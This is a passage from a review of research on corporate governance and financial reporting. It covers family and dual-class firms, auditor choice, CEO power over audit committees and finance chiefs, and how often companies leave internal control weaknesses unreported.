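| All material weaknesses | 9 (3.0%) | 27 (10.1%) |

In the table, company-wide weaknesses were about equally common in both groups, and family firms had fewer weaknesses overall only because they had fewer narrow ones. This differs slightly from Weiss's summary that family firms have fewer weaknesses but more serious ones. Management override is a company-wide weakness, and the Israeli result, with seven cases against five, is based on too few to show whether families restrain it or make it worse.

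Weaknesses at family firms were also associated with a larger drop in the quality of reported profits, and share prices fell about twice as much on disclosure as at other firms. Investors may assume that when a family firm has a weakness, it is a serious one. Ma, Ma and Tian (2016), in *Family control, accounting misstatements, and market reactions to restatements*, found a similar pattern in matched pairs of Chinese companies. Family control made misstatements less likely, but investors reacted significantly more negatively when a family firm did restate its accounts.

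A second Chinese study is harder to reconcile with the American evidence, because it concerns votes in excess of ownership. In *Excess control rights in family firms*, Shi, Connelly and Li (2022) studied 2,516 listed companies from 2003 to 2014. They counted misconduct only if the Chinese securities regulator had investigated a company and found it guilty. Excess votes were associated with less misconduct at family firms than at other firms. The association was stronger if a relative chaired the board or if the family was well known to the public.

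Shi and colleagues explain this with what they call socioemotional wealth, the value that a family places on its name, its legacy and its attachment to the business. A scandal damages these as well as the share price, and extra votes give the family the power to stop a hired manager from causing one. The two stronger results fit this explanation, since a prominent family has more reputation to lose. But a prominent family may also have friends in government, and the data would look much the same if the regulator was more lenient with such families.

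### What could reconcile the results

One possible explanation is the size of the wedge between a family's votes and its ownership. The Israeli families owned 54.8% of their companies on average, and companies on the Tel Aviv exchange had a single class of shares. A family with that stake bears $548,000 of the loss when $1 million is diverted, more than twice the share borne by the median American insiders in the opening example. Bardhan and his co-authors traced their result to dual-class companies, where the family bears less of the loss. Both findings are consistent with families being more careful when they own more of the company and less careful when their votes exceed their ownership.

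The Israeli wedge may be larger than share classes alone would create, however, because families can also separate votes from ownership through chains of holding companies, which were common in Israel at the time. A family that owns 60% of one company, which owns 60% of a second, controls the second while holding only 36% of the claim on its profits. Excess votes in China also usually came from such chains, since the mainland exchanges did not yet allow extra-vote shares, but there they were associated with less misconduct, so the wedge cannot be the whole explanation.

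The results also depend on who is able to cheat. Shi and colleagues treat the hired manager as the likely wrongdoer and the family as the supervisor, and a supervisor with more votes can be stricter. In the American explanation, the family runs the company, so extra votes protect the people the controls are supposed to restrain. Forst and Hettler found that at 53% of their dual-class companies, a founder or descendant held a quarter of the votes and also worked as an executive. On this view, a family should want strong controls over everyone except itself. That would fit the Israeli table rather well, since it lists few errors in individual accounts but no fewer cases of weakness at the top.

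Founders may also differ from the families that succeed them. *Not All Family Firms Are Alike* (Cumming, Hernandez and Ji, 2026) separates the two in 8,634 annual observations of US companies from 2007 to 2018. Its outcome measure is the number of alerts from NASDAQ's market-surveillance software, which compares each half-hour of trading in a share with the same half-hour over the previous 30 trading days. The software raises an alert if at least three of five measures, such as volume and price change, are far outside their usual range. The average company had 7.9 alerts a year.

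Companies run by their founders had 9.5% fewer alerts than comparable companies. Companies where relatives held both an executive post and a board seat had 21% more, and those where the family also had at least 20% of the votes and more than one generation was involved had 47% more. An alert is only a sign of unusual trading, and the trader may have nothing to do with the company. But Cumming and his co-authors also found larger discretionary accruals in the accounts of both kinds of family-governed company, and not in those of companies run by founders.

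The split would help to explain why studies that put founders and heirs in one group, as Agrawal and Chadha did, get unstable results. But the founder group contains 1,046 observations, the second group 107, and the third only 21, from four companies, so a single unusual company could account for the 47%. The problem seems to be a family holding several positions at once rather than heirs as such, because companies managed by descendants did not have more alerts. The association also weakened where institutional investors, such as pension funds, owned more of the shares, which suggests that outsiders with large stakes can partly make up for a compliant board.

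The studies define family firms differently. About 1% of the observations in the American sample meet the condition that one relative is an executive and another is a director, while 53% of Weiss's companies count as family-owned under a rule that sounds nearly as strict. Forst and Hettler cite a study that classified 46% of S&P 1500 companies as family firms. Some of the disagreement about family firms probably arises because the studies differ in which companies they include.

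### Dual-class companies and their auditors

Forst and Hettler studied 499 US dual-class companies from 2000 to 2016 and found that those with a wider wedge tended to choose more demanding auditors, the opposite of what one would expect if controlling families wanted poor oversight of the accounts. These companies were more likely to hire a specialist in their industry or one of the Big 4, the largest international accounting firms, and they paid higher audit fees. They also bought less consulting and other non-audit work from their auditor relative to the audit itself, and their fees made up a smaller part of the income of the auditor's local office. The last two findings matter because an auditor who depends on a client's money may hesitate to report a problem.

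The proposed reason is that investors pay less for a company's shares if insiders could exploit outside shareholders, which also reduces the value of the insiders' own shares. Insiders can hire a strict auditor to reassure investors and recover part of the discount, which Forst and Hettler call self-bonding. They found that a wide gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership stake lowered a company's market value relative to its assets, but by less if the company had a better audit.

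Most of the results held in other versions of the analysis. The result for non-audit work lost statistical significance once Forst and Hettler allowed for insiders choosing their own wedge, and the result for the Big 4 lost significance when they matched dual-class companies with single-class ones. Earlier studies had disagreed. Niu, for example, found that Canadian companies with dual-class shares bought more non-audit work from their auditors. Part of the disagreement may come from treating dual-class status as a yes-or-no question. In about 5% of Forst and Hettler's observations, insiders held the shares with fewer votes, so they had less control than their ownership would normally give them.

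Studies of family firms in general report different results. *Assessing financial reporting quality of family firms* (2015) finds that auditors charge family firms significantly less than others, and attributes this to better accounts that need less checking. A low fee could equally mean that the family did not want much checking. *The effect of governance on specialist auditor choice and audit fees* offers some support for both explanations. Family firms with strong boards were more likely than nonfamily firms to hire specialist auditors, and they reported higher-quality profits. Family firms with weak boards asked for less audit work, but the quality of their reported profits was no worse than at nonfamily firms.

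Among family firms in the S&P 500, those with dual-class shares report more material weaknesses in their internal controls. Bardhan and his co-authors read the extra weaknesses as a sign of entrenchment, and they may be right, but stricter auditing could also explain them. A company reports a material weakness only after somebody has found it, and a stricter auditor finds more. If dual-class companies hire stricter auditors, they could report more weaknesses than other family firms even if their controls are just as good.

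A good auditor also gives outside shareholders only limited protection. Auditors check whether the accounts follow the rules and whether the company has disclosed its dealings with insiders, but they have no say over whether those dealings were a good idea. The relative's excessive salary in the opening example would pass even a strict audit if the company recorded it correctly and made any required disclosures.

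### The new dual-class companies

Most of this evidence comes from an older kind of dual-class company than those now going public. In the 2012 ISS study, controlled companies with several share classes had been under their current form of control for an average of 28 years. Founders' relatives and descendants held the votes at many of the dual-class companies. More than half of the media companies in the S&P 1500 were controlled.

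*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) covers 3,290 companies that went public in the United States between 2000 and 2025. Over that period, the share of new listings with unequal votes rose from about 10% to about 35%. The growth came mostly from companies backed by venture capital, and since 2015 it has been strongest in technology. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, is the largest example. Dual-class companies are bigger than average, so they make up a larger part of the market by value than by number.

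Founders are also more prominent at dual-class companies. At listing, a founder was chief executive at 47% of them, compared with 38% of single-class companies. The gap was under two percentage points for listings up to 2012 and about ten points after that. The two groups' boards were similar in size, proportion of non-executive directors, number of women, directors' ages and how many other boards the directors sat on. But Adams and Ferreira lacked the data to measure whether directors were truly independent, and their comparison does not cover financial expertise, the trait with the best record in the restatement studies.

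They found no sign that extra votes keep chief executives in their jobs longer. Over the first ten years after listing, the chief executive at the time of listing could expect to serve 6.5 years at a single-class company and 6.2 at a dual-class one, a negligible difference. Founders stayed about 1.1 years longer than other chief executives, but founders with extra votes stayed as long as founders without them, to within a few months. The estimates are less reliable for very long tenures, because only 21 dual-class founders were still in charge eleven years after listing.

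Adams and Ferreira point to theories in which extra votes make it easier to hand over control. At a single-class company, a buyer who wants control has to purchase a large block of shares from an incumbent who knows their value better and may hold out for too high a price. With extra-vote shares, a smaller block is enough, so there is less to negotiate. This may be part of the explanation. But a founder can also step down without selling, by handing the job to a deputy while keeping most of the votes and continuing to choose the directors. In the data, that looks like a departure. Time as chief executive is therefore a poor guide to how long a founder keeps power over the people who run the controls.

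The findings on old family companies may not apply well to newer ones. Bardhan and his co-authors published their study in 2015, before most of the technology listings, and the American evidence is somewhat more favourable to founders than to families. The newer companies also start out under lighter scrutiny. Kamonjoh cites a survey by the law firm Morrison Foerster, which found that 15% of 580 emerging growth companies that listed between 2013 and 2015 had several classes of shares. Until such a company loses its exemption from the auditor's report, outsiders learn about any weakness mainly from the founder's own management.

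## Powerful chief executives, audit committees and finance chiefs

Companies with financial experts on the audit committee tend to have fewer control weaknesses, but this advantage disappears when the chief executive is powerful enough. *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness* (Lisic, Neal and colleagues, 2016) reports this pattern in a sample where every audit committee was completely independent, and concludes that a committee can look effective on paper without being effective in practice. Financial expertise had the best record of any board trait in the restatement studies, so a fairly dependable check may fail in the companies that most need it.

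### When an expert stops making a difference

Independence did not vary in the sample, so Lisic and colleagues compared audit committees by financial expertise. They judged each committee's supervision by whether the company had internal control weaknesses.

Their index of CEO power combined ten traits. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) later adapted the index and describes its changes, which imply what the original ten probably were. They cover Finkelstein's four sources of power. The structural traits are chairing the board and pay relative to the next-best-paid executive. The ownership traits are the percentage of shares held and founder status. The expert traits are years as chief executive, years in earlier executive posts at the company, and the number of those posts. The prestige traits are seats on listed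 companies' boards, seats on private companies' boards, and an elite degree.

Founder status is only one of ten traits in the index of CEO power, so a hired chief executive with a long career and a large salary can easily outscore a founder. In Bedford and colleagues' sample, 8% of chief executives were founders. Results from such an index therefore mostly describe powerful hired managers, and they apply to founders only to the extent that the same mechanism works for both.

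A regression that tests whether power changes the value of expertise has this form:

log-odds of a weakness = a + b × Expertise + c × Power + d × (Expertise × Power) + other company traits

Collecting the terms that contain expertise gives its effect at any level of power:

effect of expertise = b + d × Power

In these terms, Lisic and colleagues found that b is negative and d is positive. Expertise therefore goes with fewer weaknesses when the chief executive's power is low, but this benefit shrinks steadily as power rises and reaches zero where Power = −b/d. The table illustrates this with invented coefficients, b = −0.6 and d = 0.1, on a power scale from 0 to 10. It assumes that 10% of companies without an expert have a weakness, whatever the chief executive's power.

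| Power score | Effect on log-odds | Odds ratio | Companies with an expert that have a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 8 | +0.2 | 1.22 | 11.9% |

With these numbers, the expert's benefit falls to zero at a score of 6. Experts appear to make things worse in the bottom row because the model fits a straight line, which keeps rising past zero whether or not the true effect does. Estimates for very powerful chief executives are also imprecise because there are so few of them. On the 12-point index that Bedford and colleagues built, the middle half of scores ran from 3 to 6, and only about one in a hundred was above 9. An effect that is "no longer negative" at the top of the scale could be zero or a modest benefit that is hard to detect with so few cases. The practical importance of the finding depends on how many companies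 score above the point where the estimated effect reaches zero.

Lisic and colleagues suggest that a powerful chief executive can withhold financial information from the audit committee. Suppose a company lowers its estimate of the share of customer debts that will go unpaid from 5% to 3%, which raises profit. An expert director would ask for a list of overdue invoices. If the finance staff can answer freely, the director may see that late payments have risen and challenge the estimate. If everything passes through the chief executive, the director may get a one-page summary and a plausible story about better collection, with little evidence to check it against. The effect of power was also stronger where chief executives extracted more from the company through insider trading (trading in its shares). This fits the explanation, because these executives had more to gain from a poorly informed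 committee.

The main objection is that an expert, like a strict auditor, may both improve the controls and reveal more of the weaknesses that remain. For example, among 100 companies with powerful chief executives and no experts, ten might have weak controls but only five admit it. With experts, perhaps six would have weak controls and five would admit it. The experts would have prevented weak controls at four companies, but the number reported would still be five. If powerful chief executives hide more weaknesses to begin with, experts have more to reveal, so this masking would be strongest where Lisic and colleagues found that the benefit disappears.

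Companies also appoint experts in response to trouble. Bedford and colleagues give the example of Groupon, an online discount business. After it restated its accounts, critics faulted it for having no accounting expert on its audit committee. Within months it appointed a former vice-chair of the accounting firm Deloitte to chair the committee. A study of Groupon at that point would find both an expert and a restatement, although the restatement came first.

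### Choosing a more agreeable expert

Hiding information from a capable director takes continual effort, as Bedford and colleagues point out, and a chief executive could avoid that effort by influencing who joins the audit committee. Post-2002 rules generally keep chief executives off the nominating committee, which proposes directors, but chief executives can still make their preferences known, and a founder with most of the votes can do so openly. Bedford and colleagues cite interviews in which 73% of directors said that chief executives influence the choice of audit committee members.

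Bedford and colleagues used 21,039 annual observations of US listed companies from 2006 to 2017. They defined an accounting expert as someone who had prepared or audited a listed company's accounts, for instance as a finance chief, controller or audit partner. The audit committee had at least one such expert in about 85% of the observations. They measured the chief executive's power with an index of 12 traits, each scored zero or one. They kept nine of the ten earlier traits, dropping the number of previous executive posts, and added three for the chief executive's professional, educational and other social ties to the nominating committee.

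Companies with more powerful chief executives were less likely to appoint accounting experts to their audit committees. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of power, a rise of three points on the power measure, lowered the chance by about three percentage points. Bedford and colleagues describe this as a 23% reduction, comparing it with the 13% of all company-years in which experts joined committees. But the regression covers only the 5,990 company-years in which the committee took on a new member. In at least 31% of those, the newcomers included an expert, so the reduction is at most about 10%. The model, which includes more than 20 other company traits, explains only about 2% of the variation in these appointments.

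The differences in the kind of expert on the committee are larger. In the raw figures, 81% of the experts at companies with less powerful chief executives had no social ties to their chief executive, compared with 65% at companies with more powerful ones. In the regression, the same three-point rise in power lowered the share of independent experts by about 13 percentage points. Some of this may result from how power is measured, because the same person often sits on both the audit and nominating committees. An old colleague of the chief executive who sits on both can raise the power score and lower the count of independent experts.

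It is less clear whether friendlier experts lead to worse accounts. Bedford and colleagues looked at companies whose profits met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent a share. Companies with powerful chief executives and larger discretionary accruals were more likely to be in this group. The link was statistically significant where the audit committee's experts were weak, but not where they were strong. However, the two estimates are nearly the same, 0.055 and 0.049, and the margin of error around the difference is far larger than the difference itself. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence that strong experts restrain powerful chief executives.

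Accounting experts might themselves avoid domineering chief executives, which would produce the same shortage. Bedford and colleagues tested this by looking at states that make it harder for shareholders to sue directors. If experts were staying away for fear of lawsuits, the shortage should be smaller there, but it was not. It was also no smaller at companies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired. Experts were also slightly less likely to leave powerful chief executives, and accepted lower pay from them. These last two results are weaker than they look, because directors who would have objected to the chief executive may never have joined, and those who did join may have been friends.

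### Whether the two studies conflict

Lisic and colleagues report that the chief executive's involvement in selecting directors does not explain their result, while Bedford and colleagues conclude that powerful chief executives weaken the audit committee by influencing who is selected. Both conclusions can be right, because Lisic and colleagues estimate how much good an expert does once on the committee, whereas Bedford and colleagues estimate how likely a company is to appoint one. A chief executive could keep some experts off the committee and withhold information from the rest.

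The two studies would conflict if experts at companies with powerful chief executives did less good because they were the chief executive's friends. Expertise would then lose its value because of how the experts were selected, which Lisic and colleagues say is not the explanation. How firmly they can rule it out depends on how well their test captures informal influence. A chief executive with no formal part in nominations may still have old colleagues on the nominating committee, the route Bedford and colleagues emphasize. Their estimates suggest that the number of experts changes too little to explain why the whole effect of expertise disappears, though the experts' loss of independence might explain some of it.

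If a committee is weak because of how its expert is chosen, it would help to have shareholders other than the chief executive make the choice. If it is weak because the expert lacks information, even an excellent and wholly independent expert will need direct access to the auditor and to finance staff who can speak without fear of losing their jobs.

### Why finance chiefs join in

The audit committee relies mainly on the finance chief for financial information, and the finance chief usually reports to the chief executive. In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2010) asked whether finance chiefs manipulate accounts for their own profit or because the chief executive presses them to. According to the Foster School of Business' *Who Cooks the Books?*, the sample was 676 companies that the SEC accused of manipulating their accounts between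 1982 and 2005. The researchers compared these with companies that had faced no such accusation.

Finance chiefs of companies accused of manipulation had about the same incentives from shares and options as other finance chiefs, which suggests that greed was not their motive. The chief executives of the accused companies had significantly stronger share incentives than their counterparts, and more power. When the manipulation came out, finance chiefs lost their jobs, and some faced fines, criminal charges or limits on future employment.

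Accused companies had replaced their finance chiefs more often than the other companies had in the three years before the manipulation began. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that some finance chiefs lost their jobs for refusing to take part. To outsiders, this would look like ordinary turnover. The finance chief would leave, the chief executive would recommend a more compliant successor, and the board would approve. The SEC also described the chief executive as the scheme's orchestrator more often than the finance chief, and it was more likely to ask chief executives to hand back their gains.

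All of this evidence of pressure is indirect. Finance chiefs may leave a company because its business is deteriorating, which also gives the remaining managers a reason to manipulate the accounts. The SEC's descriptions may partly reflect bargaining, since a finance chief who cooperates with investigators has a strong incentive to blame the chief executive. Some finance chiefs also instigate fraud themselves, as at WorldCom.

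Feng and colleagues recognized that their results could mislead if the SEC tended to pursue companies with powerful chief executives, but they knew of no evidence that it did. Bai, Khurana and Wang later found that the SEC took a closer interest in founder-CEOs. Because measures of power often include founder status, this suggests that the SEC may tend to pursue companies with powerful chief executives, which makes the difference in chief executives' power less certain. It matters less for the comparison of share incentives and has no obvious bearing on the earlier departures of finance chiefs.

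A finance chief who goes along with manipulation can also lose the job. Florackis and Sainani (2020) cite research by Leone and Liu, who found that companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to dismiss the finance chief after accounting irregularities, apparently as a scapegoat. Dismissal after getting caught is uncertain and some years away, so it is probably easier to accept than the risk of losing the job now by refusing.

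*Managing Earnings for My Boss?* (Wu, 2017) treats national awards for excellent finance chiefs as events that suddenly improved the winners' standing in the job market. Compared with similar finance chiefs who did not win, winners gained career opportunities and pay, and their chief executives' power over them fell substantially. The paper's results on earnings management are consistent with the view that this balance of power matters. This design is better suited to showing causation than comparing companies with strong and weak finance chiefs, because an outside body, not the chief executive, changes the balance. But award judges may favour people whose careers were already improving, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the winners were matched with non-winners.

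One remedy is to give the board or audit committee more say in hiring, evaluating and retaining the finance chief. Terry Shevlin, one of the researchers who studied the accused companies, notes that the finance chief reports directly to the audit committee at some companies, though he thinks this is difficult in practice. A chief executive who cannot dismiss the finance chief loses the most obvious way to pressure them, but still controls much of their daily work, budget and access to information.

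### Executives and directors who owe their jobs to the chief executive

Over time, a chief executive replaces the predecessor's people. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) tested whether this raises the risk of fraud. It measured the share of the four top executives below the chief executive, and the share of directors, who took up their posts under the current chief executive. Both shares tend to rise with time in office, so the study controlled for tenure.

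The sample covers 2,736 companies from 1996 to 2006, or 17,797 annual observations. It contains 309 frauds in which the authorities or private plaintiffs named the chief executive. These frauds span 873 company-years, an average of nearly three years each. Companies where the chief executive had appointed more of the executives and directors were more likely to commit fraud, and their frauds were less likely to be detected.

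To separate committing fraud from getting caught, Khanna and colleagues used a statistical model based on the following relation:

chance of an observed fraud = chance of committing fraud × chance of detection if committed

Suppose 10% of companies commit fraud and half of those are caught, so investigators detect fraud at 5% of companies. If appointed colleagues raised the fraud rate to 15% and lowered the detection rate to a third, investigators would still detect fraud at 5% of companies, and a simple comparison would show no difference. The model estimates the chances of fraud and detection separately, which matched samples like those of Agrawal and Chadha cannot do.

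Separating the commission of fraud from its detection, however, requires researchers to assume that some factors affect the chance of detection but not the chance of committing fraud, or the reverse. Nobody can check this assumption against the frauds that stayed hidden. If it is wrong, researchers may mistake a difference in detection for a difference in conduct. This is the study's most serious problem, and a larger sample would not fix it.

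Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a chief executive who already plans a fraud may choose accomplices. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2014) addresses this by using deaths among executives and directors, which create vacancies for reasons unrelated to fraud, as well as the deaths of chief executives and the remoteness of company headquarters. The results held. Deaths are a reasonable source of chance variation, but remoteness is more doubtful, since a company far from large cities may also be far from reporters and regulators who might have uncovered the fraud.

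Fraud seems to be less risky and easier to carry out when chief executives have appointed their colleagues. These colleagues delay its discovery, and the chief executive is less likely to lose the job when it comes out. Khanna and colleagues also take the number of people charged as a sign that the fraud needed less coordination. Ties from school, earlier jobs or clubs had no significant effect on fraud, which is somewhat surprising because Bedford and colleagues emphasize such ties. Old ties may help a friend get a seat, while the appointment itself creates the sense of debt. Khanna and colleagues likewise suggest that people feel more loyalty to whoever gave them the job than to someone who went to the same university.

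One study suggests that chief executives profit from such loyalty even without fraud. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Incumbent CEOs Working With New CFOs Earn 10% More Money*, chief executives who were in office before their finance chief arrived earned about 10% more, which is more than $300,000 at the median pay of $3.19 million. Bill Mayew, one of the researchers, argues that chief executives have more power over a finance chief they helped to hire, and may press for profits that just meet analysts' forecasts. But successful chief executives might be both better paid and freer to choose their finance chief, so the pay gap alone doesn't show that they put pressure on finance chiefs.

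A founder who has always run the company has usually appointed, or at least approved, nearly all of its executives and directors, so both fractions in the measure will be close to 100%. Part of what other studies attribute to founder status could therefore be an effect of appointments, and a hired chief executive could reach the same position by staying long enough. If appointments are part of the cause, replacing a few directors with people the founder did not choose might help even while the founder stays.

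Of the standard forms of supervision that Khanna and colleagues examined, only an independent audit committee helped counteract the effect. Agrawal and Chadha had found no benefit from independence, but the committees they studied varied little in how independent they were, and a small difference might matter only where the chief executive had chosen the rest of the team. Listed companies have since been required to make their audit committees fully independent, so they no longer differ in this respect.

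### Subordinates with careers ahead of them

Subordinate executives can also restrain a chief executive if they have a reason to. *Internal governance and internal control material weaknesses* (Dao, Pham and Xu, 2024) starts from the idea that younger executives have more to lose from a scandal, because their future earnings depend on their reputation and they may hope to run the company themselves. A chief executive a year from retirement might prefer to save money on controls, even though a 45-year-old deputy would still have to deal with the consequences.

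Using data from 2004 to 2018, Dao and colleagues scored each company on what they call internal governance:

score = standardized years to retirement + standardized pay ratio

Years to retirement is an average for the subordinate executives, and the pay ratio is their average pay divided by the chief executive's. Both are standardized, meaning they are measured in standard deviations from the average company. A team far above average on one and equally far below on the other would score zero, the same as a team that is average on both.

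Companies with higher scores were less likely to report a material weakness, reported fewer of them, and were less likely to report them for several years. This held for both company-wide weaknesses and those in single accounts. But when Dao and colleagues tested the score's components separately, only years to retirement was associated with a company's chance of reporting a weakness. The pay ratio was not, although it is the component that comes closest to measuring the chief executive's dominance, and relative pay is part of the power indices of both Lisic and Bedford. The study therefore supports the claim that subordinates need a reason to resist, but gives little support to the claim that they need comparable standing.

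Young executives are more common in some kinds of company than in others, which could distort the result. Young companies generally have worse controls, though, and that would work against the finding. A more serious concern is that executives with long careers ahead may also have the most to lose from disclosing a weakness. They could protect their careers by fixing the controls or by keeping quiet about the problems, and either would reduce the number of weaknesses reported.

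In *Essays on Corporate Fraud and Governance*, a doctoral dissertation, Zhang (2013) found that companies were less likely to commit fraud when other executives monitored the chief executive more strongly. Zhang measured this monitoring by the fraction of those executives hired before the current chief executive. This is nearly the reverse of the measure that Khanna and colleagues used, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it would be if they had approached the question differently. The association was stronger where other forms of governance were weak, which suggests that colleagues can partly make up for a poor board. Zhang also argues that the check fails when subordinates take part in the fraud, which is true almost by definition.

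Executives rarely resist by going public. Zhang cites a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that identified 27 cases of fraud exposed by employees between 1996 and 2004, and the known whistle-blower was a top executive in only three of them. In the theories that Zhang draws on, subordinates resist by putting less effort into plans they object to, so the chief executive, who needs their work, has to take their views into account. They have more influence when they are hard to replace. Zhang found that the association was stronger in industries where companies differ more from one another, so that an executive's knowledge of one company is worth less at the next and a newcomer would take longer to learn the job.

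## Weak controls that companies do not report

Most of the studies of audit committees and executives count the control weaknesses that companies report, so they miss any weakness that nobody finds or that the company does not disclose. Managers influence whether weaknesses are found, because they decide how many people look for problems and what those people can see. They also influence whether weaknesses are disclosed, because they write and sign the assessment. A company with a dominant chief executive could therefore have weaker controls than other companies but report fewer weaknesses.

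### How often companies stay silent

Researchers can seldom observe a weakness that nobody reported. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) therefore examines companies that restated their accounts and whose controls turned out to have been weak while the accounts were wrong. In a summary of the paper, Rice and Weber (2011) report that only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness at the time. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective. The share that disclosed a weakness also declined over the years, so a fall in reported weaknesses does not show that controls improved.

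A later study, *The effectiveness of the auditor’s opinion on the internal controls*, found nearly the same share. Of 53 companies that restated between 2005 and 2018, 34% had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the misstatement or in the year before it. With so few companies, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

Companies may report more than a third of all their weaknesses. A company that finds and fixes a weakness before it causes an error has nothing to restate, so it does not appear in these samples. Some of the weaknesses may also have been hard to see before a material misstatement provided strong evidence of them. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to weaknesses that do not lead to restatements.

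Companies were more likely to leave weak controls unreported if they were large, needed outside capital, paid their auditor a lot for non-audit work or used one of the biggest audit firms. They were more likely to disclose them if they were in poor financial health, had a history of reporting or control problems, had recently changed their auditor or managers, or had an auditor who put in more effort. The result on new managers is the most relevant to CEO power, because a new chief executive can blame a weakness on a predecessor, while a founder who has always run the company would have to admit their own failure.

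The result for the biggest audit firms may be misleading. If their auditors usually catch errors before publication, few of their clients restate, and those few are the ones whose auditors missed both the error and the weakness.

Some weak controls go unreported because of auditors' mistakes rather than deliberate concealment. In *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used private inspection data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises US auditors. They found that auditors failed to report weaknesses partly because they had not identified the relevant controls. Poor incentives and a lack of expertise also contributed. According to *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, a CFO magazine article about another study, auditors who flag material weaknesses damage their reputation with clients. The more unreported weaknesses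 result from auditors' mistakes, the less a chief executive's power explains them, although a chief executive can make such mistakes more likely by keeping auditors away from well-informed staff.

Internal auditors, the employees who check a company's own controls, may also be lenient towards whoever oversees their work. Gramling and Schneider (2018), in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, examined whether internal auditors judge deficiencies differently depending on who has the most influence over them. They warn that if the audit committee is the main overseer, internal auditors may under-report cases in which the committee is itself a material weakness. A chief executive who controls the internal auditors might benefit from the same leniency, but the warning concerns only audit committees.

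The threat of punishment does little to encourage disclosure. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no evidence that restating companies faced more penalties if they had kept quiet about weak controls, and penalties were more likely for companies that had disclosed them. Of the 659 restating companies in the sample, 134 had reported a weakness before announcing the restatement (Global Compliance News, *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire*, 2015). One reason may be that managers who have reported a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they knew nothing about it. Another may be that companies in poor financial health are more likely both to disclose weaknesses and to be sued. In a press release from the American Accounting Association, a body of accounting academics, the researchers say strict enforcement would be hard because assessing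 controls takes so much judgement.

### How the recorded count can mislead

The three steps multiply:

recorded rate = share of companies with a weakness × share of those that find it × share of those that disclose it

The table applies this to three invented groups of companies.

| Companies | Have a weakness | Find it | Disclose it once found | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chief executive | 10% | 50% | 80% | 4% |
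| Powerful chief executive | 20% | 40% | 50% | 4% |
| Founder under closer scrutiny | 10% | 75% | 80% | 6% |

If companies with powerful chief executives were twice as likely as others to have a weakness but reported it only 20% of the time instead of 40%, the recorded rates would be equal and a study would find an odds ratio of 1. Among 1,000 companies of each type, 200 with powerful chief executives and 100 of the others might have a weakness, and 40 in each group would report it. The other 960 in each group would report sound controls, but 160 of those with powerful chief executives would have a weakness, compared with 60 of the others. The difference might show up years later as more restatements after clean reports, unless powerful chief executives could also delay restatements. The halved reporting rate is an assumption. Rice and Weber's results make it plausible that some managers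 report much less than others, but do not show that powerful ones do.

The founder-led companies in the last row have the same controls as the ordinary ones and differ only in how closely they are scrutinized, but a study would find that their odds of a weakness were about 1.5 times as high. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, show that scrutiny can change the number of weaknesses reported. When inspectors found more faults in auditors' work on internal controls, the auditors responded by issuing more adverse opinions to clients whose controls were already weak.

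Rice and Weber's results strengthen the case that stricter auditing explains some of the extra weaknesses that Bardhan, Lin and Wu found at dual-class family firms. Rice and Weber found that disclosure was more likely where auditors put in more effort and less likely where non-audit fees were higher. Forst and Hettler found that companies whose insiders' voting rights far exceeded their share of the equity paid higher audit fees and bought less non-audit work.

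The SEC's 2026 proposal would reduce scrutiny most at smaller and newly listed companies. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports that about 81% of companies, with 6.5% of total public float, would not need an auditor's report on their controls. The number of recorded weaknesses could then fall without any change in the controls, although a narrower exemption in 2020 had no significant effect on what managers reported.

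### Whether a reported weakness predicts fraud

If companies leave out so many weaknesses, investors might learn very little from the ones they do report. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, tested this by checking whether reported weaknesses predict fraud by top managers. An earlier draft, Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015), describes the method. They took 14,093 auditors' opinions on internal controls for fiscal years ending from November 2004 to December 2007, of which 1,488 cited a material weakness. They then looked for frauds that came to light within three years of each opinion, leaving out the first week in case the auditor already knew of the fraud. They found 127 cases in settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions.

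They paired companies that had reported a weakness with similar companies that had not, with 1,406 observations in each group. Fraud later emerged in 2.49% of the first group (about 35 cases) and 0.92% of the second (about 13). In a regression on the full sample, the difference was smaller but still clear, with a weakness adding 1.24 percentage points to an average risk of 1.60%.

The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) adds that auditors had reported a weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds came to light. Weakness reports made up only about 11% of all the opinions but preceded 28% of the frauds, so they have some predictive value. They are still an unreliable warning, since 91 frauds came without one and about 39 in 40 weakness reports were not followed by a revealed fraud. The cases are relevant to CEO power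 because the chief executive was named in 111 of them.

Company-wide weaknesses predicted fraud, but problems confined to one account or process did not. Donelson and colleagues examined 27 frauds that were already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, and the auditor had reported one in the area of the fraud in only five cases. They conclude that company-wide weaknesses give managers a general opportunity to cheat. The link between these weaknesses and fraud is evidence against the long-standing view that controls cannot restrain top managers, who can override them. But the most common company-wide weakness was a shortage of trained or competent accounting staff, which can arise without a domineering chief executive. Auditors cited an ineffective audit committee in only 17 cases.

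A weakness report might also lead investigators to a fraud they would otherwise have missed. Donelson and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the report, and the link between weaknesses and fraud remained. Companies with weaknesses also scored higher on a measure of fraud risk that uses accounting data, such as unusual accruals, and does not depend on anyone getting caught.

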